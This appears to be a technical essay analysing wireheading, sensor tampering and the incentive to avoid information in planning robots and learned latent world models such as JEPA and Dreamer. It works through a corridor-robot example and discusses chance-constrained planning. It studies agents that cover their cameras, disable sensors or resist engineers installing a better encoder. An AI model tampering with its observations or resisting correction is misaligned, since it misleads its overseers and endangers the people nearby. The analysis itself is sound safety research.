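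Even a well-calibrated estimator can fail in this way. Suppose that nearly all the black images in the robot's records come from power cuts at night, when the building is empty, and that a collision followed only 1% of them. An estimator that returns 1% for a black image is then well calibrated on its data. But the robot can now produce black images at noon, and the covered route would still score only 1.6. The estimator fails because $\hat h(o)$ depends on the image alone, whereas a correct update also uses the fact that the robot covered the lens. Hibbard makes the same point about his own agents, writing that if actions had no role in the utility, the agent could not account for its inability to observe when it compares possible futures. An encoder that receives only the current camera image, as in the simple planning cycle $z_0 = \mathrm{Enc}(o)$, has no information about the action unless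 a memory supplies it.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) traces the opportunity for manipulation to the observation probabilities $O(o \mid s', a)$, which an action may influence directly, whatever the state. A planner that scores observations can exploit this. But the same probabilities appear in the belief update, so a planner with a correct belief uses them to discount what it sees.

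Everitt and Hutter found a version of this mismatch when they tried to combine Hibbard's idea with learning from rewards. Their agent doesn't know the true utility function and treats each reward as evidence about it. The agent uses one distribution, $B(r \mid s)$, to predict which reward it will receive in state $s$, including the effects of tampering. It uses another, $C(r \mid s)$, to interpret rewards, and this one assumes they are accurate. A chess player that has set its sensor to always report 1 predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, then treats that reward as evidence that its position is good. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without further restrictions, this agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does, so it still gains from tampering even though it has a utility function over states.

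Their remedy is to allow only those actions after which the two distributions agree:

$$B(s \mid a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

Under this constraint, the agent's expected later belief about the utility function equals its present one, and the value of an action reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

The formula no longer contains the reward, so the agent can still learn from the rewards it receives but cannot choose an action because of what it expects to conclude from them. In the robot's case, the planner predicts a black image with certainty, while an estimator that assumes a clean lens would put the chance of seeing a collision at 40%. Because these predictions disagree, an equivalent rule would forbid covering the lens, and the designers wouldn't have to list tape, glare and photographs one by one. They would need access to both distributions,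 though, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to construct a robust pair that agrees whenever the agent has not tampered.

### Rewards computed on beliefs

Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's suggestion into a design they call belief-based rewards. The reward function takes the agent's belief state as input, and observations serve only to keep that belief grounded in reality. The belief state can be a probability distribution or the internal numbers of a neural network with memory. Everitt and colleagues note that Hibbard explained only how his proposal works in specific cases, and they ask which incentives remain in general.

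The agent may still have an incentive to interfere with its predictive model, which turns a history into beliefs. Further training or the agent's own actions can change this model, after which the same numbers may represent a different situation. The effect depends on how the agent plans for its own future.

Some agents take into account that a changed model will lead them to choose different actions later. According to Claim 8 in the paper, such an agent may have an instrumental goal of preserving its predictive model, meaning that it would do so as a means to reward. A future self with a different model would pursue the wrong things by the agent's present standards. This goal partly protects against tampering, but it could also give the agent a reason to stop engineers from installing a better encoder that detects people in wheelchairs. Alternatively, the agent could accept the new encoder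 and adjust its reward function to match, which would preserve its objective just as well.

Other agents plan as if their present model would choose all their later actions. According to Claim 9, such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence the predictive model. In the causal diagram, no path leads from an action through a future model to the reward the agent is maximising now. The algorithm predicts future beliefs with the present model and scores them with the present reward function. A robot built like this would gain nothing by staying in empty corridors until its encoder forgot what people look like, because the degraded encoder has no part in the score. It wouldn't resist the engineers either, but it also has no reason to protect its model from accidental damage.

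Claim 9 covers only changes to the model, not changes to the images it receives. If the current model already interprets a black image as "empty corridor", the robot can get the low score by covering its lens, without altering the model. Everitt and colleagues write that belief-based rewards solve the problem of tampered inputs only if the reward function can accurately infer from the belief state whether the agent has completed its task. Otherwise the agent may steer itself into belief states that the function interprets incorrectly. A stable model makes the beliefs interpretable in principle, but a function that interprets them is still needed.

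The belief must also contain the relevant facts. It cannot contain more information than the history it is computed from, and training a model to predict future observations encourages it to represent only what some future observation could reveal. In the grid with the fake diamonds, the agent can clear its view again, so the diamonds' real positions affect what it may see later, and training encourages the model to track them. If the robot knocks over a person in a corridor it never visits again, this may not affect any later image, so training may not encourage the model to represent it. Whether the latent states of today's learned models contain such facts is an empirical question.

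Both claims also assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose the building's staff watch a screen showing where the robot's model places people, and clear any corridor that looks crowded. The model then influences the world directly, and the robot could gain from a model that places crowds everywhere.

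Hibbard proves a related result that limits influence in the opposite direction, by assuming that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. Under this assumption, an agent able to rewrite itself will not change its utility function if it rewrites itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges every rewrite by its current utility function, and no successor can score higher on that function than the current policy, which already picks the best option. The proof still allows the agent's world model to change. The agent can't judge a more accurate model by looking ahead with the old one, so it has to learn the better model from its past observations.

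### Blindness without an incentive

An agent's observations can become inaccurate even if it gains nothing from corrupting them. Everitt and Hutter assume that its signal will be accurate unless the agent deliberately deludes itself. That is reasonable for an argument about incentives, but lenses degrade over time whatever the agent chooses.

Suppose the robot comes in from a cold loading bay and its lens fogs up. The encoder represents the blur as an empty corridor, so the direct route appears to cost 1 and the robot takes it. If fog raises the chance of a collision to 40%, as tape does, the true cost is 5. The safety cost was computed on the modelled world, as Hibbard recommends, and none of the robot's actions were meant to change its record.

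In his 2013 note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that his agents need an accurate model. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself trying to dry his hair. He thinks agents with inaccurate models will fail seriously in much simpler ways than self-delusion.

An error and an incentive to distort observations can cause the same collision, but they arise under different conditions. Fog forms on a robot's lens in damp air regardless of how many people are nearby, whereas a robot that gains from taping over its lens does so when the corridor is crowded. A more accurate world model tends to reduce errors, but it also makes distortions that benefit the robot easier to find.

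The planner's search blurs this distinction, since it selects the plans whose costs the model underestimates. Suppose the robot scores predicted harm rather than images, but its model underestimates the risk of driving with a covered lens. The covered route costs $1.5 + 10q$, where $q$ is the predicted risk, so it beats the detour whenever $q$ is below 15%. The true risk is 40%, but a robot that has rarely driven with a covered lens has little data to learn it from. In one of Hibbard's examples, such a mistake could arise when a rare random event happens to coincide with the steps at which the agent took a certain action, and the agent learns that the action affects the event.

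Searching harder can make this worse. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested thirteen combinations of latent world model, task and planner. In seven, the planner's final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved, and with the standard planner, the model's confidence rose as the plans got worse. Accuracy on typical plans is therefore not enough. A robot whose model is wrong about covered lenses could tape over its camera just because the model predicts fewer collisions that way, even if the robot gained nothing from a false record.

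## Can a limit on believed risk reward an agent for not looking?

When a safety cost averages harm over a correct belief, an agent gains nothing from a distortion it foresees. A limit on believed risk is a threshold rather than an average, so it can still reward the agent for not looking. Suppose a robot may enter a corridor only if it believes the chance of hitting someone is at most 5%. It can then lower its safety cost by not finding out who is in the corridor, without falsifying anything.

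### Why free information can't raise an expected cost

Suppose an agent minimises expected cost, and someone offers it an extra observation that costs nothing and leaves the world unchanged. The offer can't make the agent worse off, since it can ignore what it sees and act as it would have acted anyway. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, turn this into a short proof. They write it for rewards, but it works the same way for costs. Let $C(b, a)$ be the expected cost of action $a$ under belief $b$, let $a^*$ be the best action without the observation, and let $b^o$ be the belief after observing $o$. Then

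$$\sum_o \Pr(o)\,\min_a C(b^o, a) \;\le\; \sum_o \Pr(o)\, C(b^o, a^*) \;=\; C(b, a^*)$$

The left-hand side is the average cost for an agent that picks its best action after each observation. If it always took $a^*$ instead, its average cost would rise or stay the same. The equality holds because the beliefs $b^o$ average to $b$.

The *value of information* is how much looking improves the expected result. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) computes it by comparing a planner that reacts to its observations with one that ignores them, and traces the idea to Howard's 1966 work. Arora and colleagues illustrate it with a well-known puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and the agent earns 100 for opening the other. Guessing earns 50 on average. Listening first subtracts 1 from the reward but reveals where the tiger is, so the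 agent earns 99.

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) cites a contrasting result by Blackwell that garbling an observation just before a decision never raises the best expected utility a rational agent can reach. This includes extreme garbling, such as putting tape over a lens.

The proof requires $a^*$ to remain available whatever the agent observes. A limit on believed risk breaks this condition.

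### A 4% risk under a 5% limit

The robot stands at a junction. It believes there is a 4% chance that someone is in the corridor, and if it drives in it will hit anyone who is there. The direct route takes 1 unit of time and the detour takes 3. Glancing down the corridor takes no time and always shows whether anyone is there. The planner minimises time, and the rule allows entry if the believed risk is at most 5%.

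If the robot doesn't look, its believed risk stays at 4%, so it may enter and the trip takes 1. If it looks, it finds the corridor empty 96% of the time and drives in. In the other 4% of cases its believed risk jumps to 100%, and it has to take the detour. The average time is

$$0.96 \times 1 + 0.04 \times 3 = 1.08$$

The planner therefore prefers not to look, and the value of information is $-0.08$. This is despite the fact that looking would eliminate the 4% chance of a collision.

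The robot can't ignore what it has seen, because the rule applies to its updated belief. Its *average* believed risk is 4% whether it looks or not, but the rule doesn't use the average. The shortest permitted time is 1 if the believed risk is at most 5%, and 3 if it is higher. If the robot doesn't look, its believed risk stays at 4% and the shortest permitted time is always 1, but looking sometimes raises the believed risk above 5%, which raises the shortest time to 3.

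If a penalty of 10 for each collision replaces the limit, entering without looking costs $1 + 10 \times 0.04 = 1.4$. A robot that looks and sees someone takes the detour, because the detour costs 3 and entering would cost 11. Looking therefore still costs 1.08 on average, which is less than 1.4, so the robot looks.

Designers who set a limit of 5% have arguably accepted a risk of 4%, which is a fair defence of the single crossing. But the limit weighs the same harm so differently in different cases that no fixed penalty per collision would produce the same choices. By not looking, the robot saves 0.08 units of time and causes 0.04 extra collisions on average, which is worthwhile only if a collision counts as less than 2 units of time. At a risk of 6%, a robot with no camera has to take the detour, which adds 2 units of time to avoid 0.06 collisions, or about 33 units per collision.

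If the robot has a camera, a believed risk of 6% reverses its incentive and gives it a reason to look. Without looking, it has to take the detour at a cost of 3, while looking lowers the average cost to 1.12. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) point out in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* that a robot that is too uncertain can't guarantee its safety, so the problem itself forces it to gather information. Under a limit like the one in the corridor, that pressure ends once the believed risk is down to 5%.

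Even when the initial risk is above the limit, the robot can finish faster with a partial view. Suppose the risk is 10% and the robot can choose how much of the corridor its camera covers. With a full view, the average time is 1.2. If the camera catches only 53% of the people, the believed risk when it shows nobody is just under the 5% limit, so the robot is allowed to drive in. The average time then falls to about 1.11. The fastest permitted plan uses a camera just good enough to satisfy the rule, and about 4.7% of trips still end in a collision.

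The robot may also spend time to stay ignorant. On average, not looking saves it the 4% chance of seeing someone multiplied by the extra time the detour takes. If the detour takes 3 units of time, the saving is 0.08, less than the 0.5 needed to cover the lens. If the detour takes 20, the saving is 0.76, so a robot whose camera always faces forward would save time by covering it, assuming the 4% already accounts for driving blind.

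### Blau's dilemma

Operations researchers ran into this problem in the 1970s while working on *chance-constrained programming*, a method for finding the best plan when some constraints only have to hold with a minimum probability. For instance, a factory might minimise its stock while requiring that it can meet demand 95% of the time.

The expected value of perfect information is how much better a plan would turn out on average if the planner knew the uncertain outcomes beforehand. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* treats it as the most anyone should pay for a survey. The expected value of sample information is the average improvement from partial evidence, such as a random sample. Normally neither value is negative, and the sample is worth no more than perfect information.

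Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave a chance-constrained example with the order reversed:

$$0 > \text{EVSI} > \text{EVPI}$$

Both kinds of information made the result worse, and perfect information made it worse than a sample did. The ordering is the same in the corridor. With a risk of 4% and a camera that detects half the people, the average time is 1.04, so the partial view has a value of $-0.04$ and the full view $-0.08$.

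Blau called this an apparent dilemma and suggested a resolution. Charnes and Cooper (1975) replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*. They referred to results that Blau "believes lead to a dilemma" and complained that he had only sketched his wider objections, which contrasted Bayesian decision theory with more classical statistics.

The argument then widened to chance-constrained programming as a whole. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, compared it with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner can correct a decision once the outcome is known but incurs a charge for the correction, much like a robot's penalty. They concluded that the method was "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper replied that their critics had made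 an error in analysing their own example. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984), in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, called this a tangential issue that left their conclusions intact.

Jagannathan (1985) returned to the question of information in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*. He derived the value of sample information for models with recourse, then obtained similar results for chance-constrained models by using a utility function under which information behaves normally. LaValle (1987) objected that the utility problem was not equivalent to the chance-constrained problem, so this result could not refute Blau's example.

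The corridor shows how such a mismatch can arise. For a robot that can't look, a penalty of 40 per collision leads to the same choices as the 5% limit, because $1 + 40p \le 3$ exactly when $p \le 0.05$. At a risk of 4%, the robot drives in under either rule. But under the penalty, driving in without looking costs 2.6 and looking costs 1.08, so information is worth 1.52. Under the limit, information is worth $-0.08$, so the robot does better by not looking.

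In *Response*, Jagannathan offered a counterexample and argued that LaValle had relied on an incorrectly stated result in claiming that the utility function must be linear in one of its arguments. *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (Nau, 1987), in the same issue of *Management Science*, reviewed the exchange and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

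The exchange did not refute Blau's inequality. Jagannathan's counterexample concerned the form of a utility function, and Nau still described the way these models value information as anomalous. The participants did not agree on whether a utility function could rescue the method. A robot's designer does not need to settle that question, because a planner that minimises time under the limit will avoid looking however one interprets the negative value of information.

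### A limit on the whole plan

Designers can instead apply the limit once, before the robot sets out, to the total probability of harm over everything that might happen. This removes the reward for not looking, because the ignore-it proof works again. If the blind plan is within the limit, a robot that looks can still carry out that plan, whatever it sees, at the same total risk of 4%.

*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives figures for an agent moving around a grid, with a limit of about 0.692 on its total expected cost. With noisy sensors, the best policy that the planning software found within the limit earned a reward of 3.426. With a full view of the state, the best policy earned 4.162. Removing the limit raised the noisy-sensor reward to 3.898, a smaller gain than the one from a full view of the state.

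The drawback is that the limit lets the robot look, see a person, predict with certainty that it will hit them, and drive in anyway. The plan "look, then drive in regardless" is allowed because its total risk, which also counts the futures in which the corridor is empty, is 4%, below the limit of 5%. The plan takes 1 unit of time, which is faster than a plan that takes the detour when someone is there. If the risk is 10%, the fastest permitted plan is to look and, on seeing someone, toss a coin to decide whether to drive in.

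Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction" in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They describe a rover choosing between two cave tunnels. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks would damage the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B is clear. The expected total cost must not exceed 5, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. If the sensor indicates rocks in tunnel A, the expected cost of entering rises to 8. The optimal plan still sends the rover in, because the expected cost after a "no rocks" reading would have been 2, and the average over the two equally likely readings is 5, which meets the limit.

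If the rover instead replans after the bad reading, with the limit of 5 applied afresh, it chooses tunnel B. But then its first plan assumed behaviour that it won't carry out, and Ho and colleagues show that it could have earned more by choosing differently at the start. In the corridor, a robot that replans with a fresh 5% limit after each observation would take the detour on seeing someone. If its planner anticipates this, the robot again faces a limit on each belief and again saves time by not looking.

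The three rules compare as follows when the risk is 4% and looking is free.

| Rule | Cost without looking | Lowest cost with a look | Value of looking | What the robot may do after seeing someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 10 per collision | 1.4 | 1.08 | 0.32 | Either route, but the detour costs less |
| 5% limit on each belief | 1 | 1.08 | −0.08 | Only the detour |
| 5% limit on the whole plan | 1 | 1 | 0 | Either route, and driving in costs less |

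The penalty gives the best behaviour here only because it is large enough. If it were below 2, the robot would look, see the person and drive in, since it would lose less that way than by taking the detour.

### Where current planners apply the limit

Vahs and colleagues sort constrained planners into those that limit an expected cost and those that limit the probability of a violation. The agent's incentive to look depends more on where in the plan the limit applies than on which quantity it limits.

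Ho and colleagues require the cost charged so far plus the expected cost of the rest of the plan to stay within the original limit after every history the agent might reach. Under this rule, the rover has to turn away from tunnel A after a bad reading. But the rule also makes the corridor robot prefer not to look, because it may enter with a believed risk of 4% but has to take the detour once it sees someone. The cost charged so far also depends on what the robot believed when it acted, so a blind crossing adds 0.04 even if the robot later learns that it hit somebody.

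A running total does at least limit how often the robot can cross blind. After one blind crossing, it has only 0.01 of its allowance left, so it can't enter a second such corridor without looking. If the limit reset at each corridor, the robot could cross every one blind, and after 20 crossings the chance of at least one collision would be 56%.

Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, also reject a limit that applies only at the start, because it lets low early costs offset high later ones. In their example, a robot reaches a crowded area, where an acceptable average risk at departure is no longer enough. They limit the expected future cost after every reachable history, with a threshold that depends on the current state. Their agent always observes the full state, so it has no choice about whether to look. If a designer applied the same rule to an agent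 that has only a belief about the state, the agent could again benefit from not looking.

Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, use two numbers. Along each possible sequence of future observations, every belief must give a probability of at least $\delta$ to being safe. The share of futures in which this holds must be at least $1 - \epsilon$:

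$$\Pr\left(\text{every } b_i \text{ satisfies } \Pr(\text{safe} \mid b_i) \ge \delta\right) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

With $\delta = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0$, every future belief has to satisfy the limit. The robot can't drive at someone it has seen. It can drive in without looking, but only if it has no way of noticing a collision. If it has a bumper sensor, in 4% of its futures it becomes certain that it has hit someone, so the rule forbids the blind crossing. The sensor removes the reward for not looking, but gives the robot a reason to disable the sensor as well.

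If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, both defects can appear. At a risk of 4%, the robot may look and drive in regardless, because only 4% of its futures fail. Now suppose the risk is 8% and the robot has no bumper and a camera that catches half the people. It sees someone in 4% of futures, which is within the 5% allowance. When it sees nobody, its believed risk is about 4.2%, which is also within the limit. It may therefore drive in on every trip, taking 1 unit of time and hitting someone on 8% of trips. With a clear camera, it would have to take the detour in at least 3% of futures, so a worse camera makes the trip faster on average.

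Zhitnikov and Indelman contrast their rule with the more common chance constraint, which limits the probability that a whole trajectory is unsafe. If a planner applies the chance constraint only at the start, the constraint averages over trajectories and ignores what the robot will believe along the way, so the robot may drive at a person it has seen. Some planners apply the constraint again from each belief before the last, which rules this out but makes crossing blind faster than looking. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) likewise applies its constraint from every belief and action in the planner's search tree. This keeps later planning sessions consistent with the current one, but the corridor robot still has the same reason not to look.

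Vahs and colleagues also limit believed risk, using a safety filter that corrects the robot's commands to keep that risk within a bound over a period of time. But separate controllers handle reaching the goal and gathering information, and the goal controller can be a standard one that takes a state as its input. Such a controller doesn't compare plans that include looking with plans that don't, so it probably wouldn't discover the advantage of not looking.

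The same is true of planners that compare fixed sequences of actions, as in the basic planning loop of LeCun's design. A fixed sequence has no branch for "if I see someone, take the detour". Zhitnikov and Indelman note that observations then cancel out of the chance constraint, so the planner computes a time of 1 and a risk of 4% whether or not the sequence includes a glance. It therefore has no reason either to look or to avoid looking. Arora and colleagues criticise a related family of simplified planners for this lack of motivation to gather information. A planner that anticipates its own reactions to observations can calculate the benefit of looking. Under a limit on each belief, it can also calculate when looking would delay it.

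## Do learned latent world models predict the world or their own sensor readings?

A correct belief update needs two sets of probabilities, one for how the world changes and one for what the sensors pick up. The agents discussed so far had both. A robot that learns its world model from recordings starts with neither, and training can only compare its predictions with recorded data. For most current latent world models, that data is the next camera image or a vector computed from it. Such a model tracks the world as far as the images reveal it. A model with memory can track more than the current image shows, but training encourages this only where remembering improves later predictions.

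### Predicting the encoding of the next image

LeCun favours a type of world model called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Its predictor learns to output the next latent state rather than the next image, so the model can leave out unpredictable detail. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) gives the example of the precise location of each blade of grass in a field.

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, use an encoder called DINOv2, which had already learned from a large collection of images, and leave it unchanged. Only the predictor learns, by minimising

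$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| \mathrm{Pred}\big(\mathrm{Enc}(o_{t-H:t}),\, a_{t-H:t}\big) - \mathrm{Enc}(o_{t+1}) \right\|^2$$

The last term, the training target, is the encoder's output for the next image the camera recorded. The true state doesn't appear in the formula. Zhou and colleagues also formally define their control problem with observations, actions and a distribution over the next observation, but no states.

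Assran and colleagues train their model in two stages. In the first, they hide patches of a video clip and train the model to predict the encoding of the hidden patches, using more than a million hours of video:

$$\left\| P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \right\|_1$$

Here $y$ is the full clip, $x$ is the clip with patches missing, $\Delta$ marks where they are missing, and $\bar{E}$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The second stage freezes the encoder and trains a new predictor that takes actions into account, using less than 62 hours of robot-arm video. The target is again the encoding of the next recorded frame, and the encoder processes each frame separately. A second loss term trains the predictor to predict two steps ahead from its own output.

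Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train the encoder and the predictor together. If prediction error were the only loss, the encoder could bring it to zero by mapping every image to the same vector. They therefore add a second term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \right\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

SIGReg pushes the latent states towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. This keeps them varied but doesn't determine what the variation represents. According to *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026), an encoder trained on next-step prediction can keep enough variability and still discard the system's unstable modes, the directions in which a small deviation grows, such as the lean of a balancing pole. A controller can't stabilise the system without information about these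 modes.

A low prediction loss won't reveal such an omission. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) points out that these models are trained to predict their own embeddings, which are the output of their encoders. If the encoder drops a person from the latent state, the predictor no longer has to predict that person.

### The covered lens in a joint-embedding model

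The losses above are as the papers report them. Their implications for a covered lens are inferred from the formulas, not from an experiment.

Suppose the robot's recordings include some drives with a covered lens. Once the lens is covered, the next image is black regardless of who is in the corridor, so the training target is always the same vector, $\mathrm{Enc}(\text{black})$, and predicting that vector minimizes the loss. A guardrail $G$ applied to the predicted latent state then returns $G(\mathrm{Enc}(\text{black}))$, whether the true risk of a collision is 40% or zero. The planner is therefore scoring what its estimator will output after the images arrive. This version of the objective rewards tampering if the estimator treats a black image as an empty corridor.

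The predictor has a short memory, because it receives several past latent states as well as the latest one. Assran and colleagues train theirs on 16-frame clips at four frames per second. If the robot covers its lens for a second and then uncovers it, the earlier frames help the predictor predict whether a person will reappear. But the guardrail is computed on the predictor's output, which for the covered moment is still the encoding of a black image.

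The planners in these three papers minimise only the distance between the final predicted latent state and the encoding of a goal image. With that cost alone, the robot has no reason to cover its lens, since a black image looks nothing like the goal. Adding a guardrail on the intermediate states gives it a reason, because it could satisfy the guardrail by covering its lens for the dangerous stretch and uncovering it before the end.

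Rare harms can also disappear from the prediction when the lens is clear. Suppose the direct route has a 30% chance of a collision, so the next image has two possible encodings, $z_{\text{hit}}$ and $z_{\text{clear}}$. The predictor returns only one vector. Squared error is minimized by the average, $0.3\,z_{\text{hit}} + 0.7\,z_{\text{clear}}$, and the guardrail's penalty for this average may not be 30% of its penalty for a collision. The absolute error that Assran and colleagues use is minimized by the median, which here is $z_{\text{clear}}$. The direct route would then seem free of risk, and the robot would take it without tampering with anything. This is a limiting case, since real encodings vary in far more than two ways, but it shows that a single predicted vector is a poor substitute for a probability distribution over outcomes.

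### A memory that training may leave empty

Dreamer, a learning agent built by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, has a world model with a recurrent memory, a vector $h_t$ that the model updates at every step:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

The full latent state is the pair $(h_t, z_t)$. According to *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), the model draws $z_t$ from $q$ while observing and from $p$ while imagining. The distribution $q$ uses the current image, and $p$ uses only the memory.

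Dreamer learns to reproduce the observation $o_t$, the reward $r_t$ and a flag $c_t$ that records whether the episode continues:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

Two further terms penalise the difference between $q$ and $p$, so that the memory learns to anticipate what the image will add.

If the robot sees a woman in the corridor and then tapes over its lens, its memory $h_t$ can still represent her, because $h_t$ is computed from the previous memory and a black image gives no evidence that she has left. A guardrail computed on $(h_t, z_t)$ could therefore still penalise driving on. Dreamer also samples its imagined futures, so a 30% risk can appear as a collision in 30% of them, whereas a joint-embedding predictor returns a single prediction that blends the possible outcomes.

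As in any model trained to predict observations, whether the memory *will* represent her depends on whether she affects something the model has to predict later. Dreamer has to predict the reward and the end of the episode as well as the images. For instance, if a bumper sensor registers each collision and the reward drops by 10, the model has to predict those drops even during drives on which every image is black, and it can predict them better if its memory represents who was there. If the designers instead compute the reward from the images, as in the covered-camera example, the covered drives contain no such drops. This too is inferred from the loss.

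Some training schemes remove part of this pressure. In the pretraining phase of *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, task rewards train a separate predictor and cannot shape the world model. Hafner and colleagues also ignore differences between $q$ and $p$ smaller than 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). Suppose the model has forgotten the woman, gives her a 50% chance of appearing when the lens is uncovered, and predicts everything else in the image correctly. Whether or not she appears, the difference is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, too small for these terms to train the memory. If the model gives her only a 10% chance and she appears, the difference is 2.3 nats, which is above the threshold.

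Dreamer trains a policy on imagined futures beforehand instead of searching through plans while it operates. Training selects that policy for its predicted rewards, so training can still favor covering the lens under the same conditions.

### What does a black image score?

For a joint-embedding model, covering the lens lowers the cost only if the guardrail gives a black image a low score. In the covered-camera example, the covered route has a lower cost than the detour if the black image scores below 1.5, on a scale where a collision scores 10.

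A learned cost is not guaranteed to be low for a black image, because training constrains it only on inputs like those in its training data. If these contained few black images, the cost of a black image could be almost anything, including very high. A robot whose guardrail scored a black image at 8 would have a strong incentive to keep its lens clean.

The form of the cost also affects whether a black image counts as safe. In *AnySafe* (2025), a user supplies an image of what to avoid, and the system counts a latent state as a failure if it is similar enough to the encoding of that image. A black image probably resembles few pictures of collisions, so this kind of cost would tend to treat it as safe. A cost based on similarity to a known safe view would tend to treat it as unsafe.

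The planner could also lose sight of people in several ways, using tape, a dark room, glare, the floor, a blank wall or a parked trolley. If each of these six had an independent one-in-three chance of getting a low score, the chance that at least one did would be $1 - (2/3)^6$, or about 91%. The chances are surely not independent, since many blank views have similar encodings. But designers who find that their guardrail gives black images a high score have checked only one of the planner's options.

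### Can the world model fill in what the camera misses?

LeCun's best reply is that these models are only parts of his design, in which a black image would count as missing data and the world model would fill in the woman from memory. On the Brown slides, he labels a JEPA's output as the representation of the world's state at the next step. He also lists persistent memory (factual, working, episodic and procedural) among the goals of AMI Labs.

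The first stage of V-JEPA 2 gives this reply some support. The hidden patches work like tape over part of the lens, and because the target encodes the *uncovered* clip, the model learns to infer what is behind the tape. Designers could train a robot's predictor the same way, by blacking out some of the input images and keeping the encodings of the originals as targets, so that it learns to represent what a clear camera would have shown.

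In the second stage, which produces the model that plans, the model instead learns to predict the encoding of the next frame as the camera recorded it. If real tape covered the lens, the target would encode the tape. DINO-WM and LeWorldModel have the same limitation. All three models appear on LeCun's slides as examples of world models that can plan, but none has the persistent memory he describes.

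Adding one would make it possible to remember the woman but would not guarantee it. The training loss would still need a target that depends on her, as it does in Dreamer. So LeCun's reply accurately describes what his architecture could do, but how well the architecture works depends on a training method that existing models still lack.

### When does an encoder recover the true state?

The encoder may still represent the true state even though the training target is an encoded observation. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that the encoder must do this under certain conditions. LeWorldModel takes its SIGReg term from the LeJEPA training method.

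They consider a world with $N$ independent state variables, such as positions and velocities, that follow a Gaussian distribution and change by small random steps:

$$s' = \rho s + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\,\eta, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The agent sees only $o = g(s)$, where $g$ is an unknown function that may scramble the variables badly, as a camera does when it turns positions into pixels. The encoder $f$ learns to give similar outputs for successive observations while its outputs stay Gaussian:

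$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\left\| f(g(s')) - f(g(s)) \right\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(g(s)) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Klindt and colleagues prove that the minimum is reached only if $f(g(s)) = Qs$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. The encoder then undoes the camera's transformation, except that it may rotate or reflect the coordinate axes.

To see why, split each output of the encoder into a part that is linear in the state, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares of the variance $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$ that add up to 1. The correlation between successive outputs is

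$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \cdots \le \rho$$

Since $\rho$ is below 1, any nonlinear share lowers the correlation, and the best encoder is purely linear.

In the broader class of worlds with independent variables, a stable distribution and additive noise, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which training always leads to a linear encoder. If training comes close to the minimum without reaching it, the error stays small. A planner that uses the latent state finds the same plan as one that uses the true state if rotating the state variables doesn't change the cost.

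That last condition excludes many safety costs. A penalty on one variable, such as the distance to the nearest person, changes when a rotation mixes that variable with others. Designers could instead fit the penalty to the rotated coordinates, which is fairly easy if the encoder is linear and they have labelled examples.

The encoder can satisfy $f(g(s)) = Qs$ only if $g$ preserves every state variable. With tape over the lens, $g$ returns the same black image for every corridor, so no encoder can tell an empty corridor from an occupied one. The proof concerns state variables that reach the images, and it assumes a fixed $g$, but a robot that can cover its lens can change $g$. Klindt and colleagues also note that their result covers the state side of a world model, and that the agent still has to learn how actions change the state.

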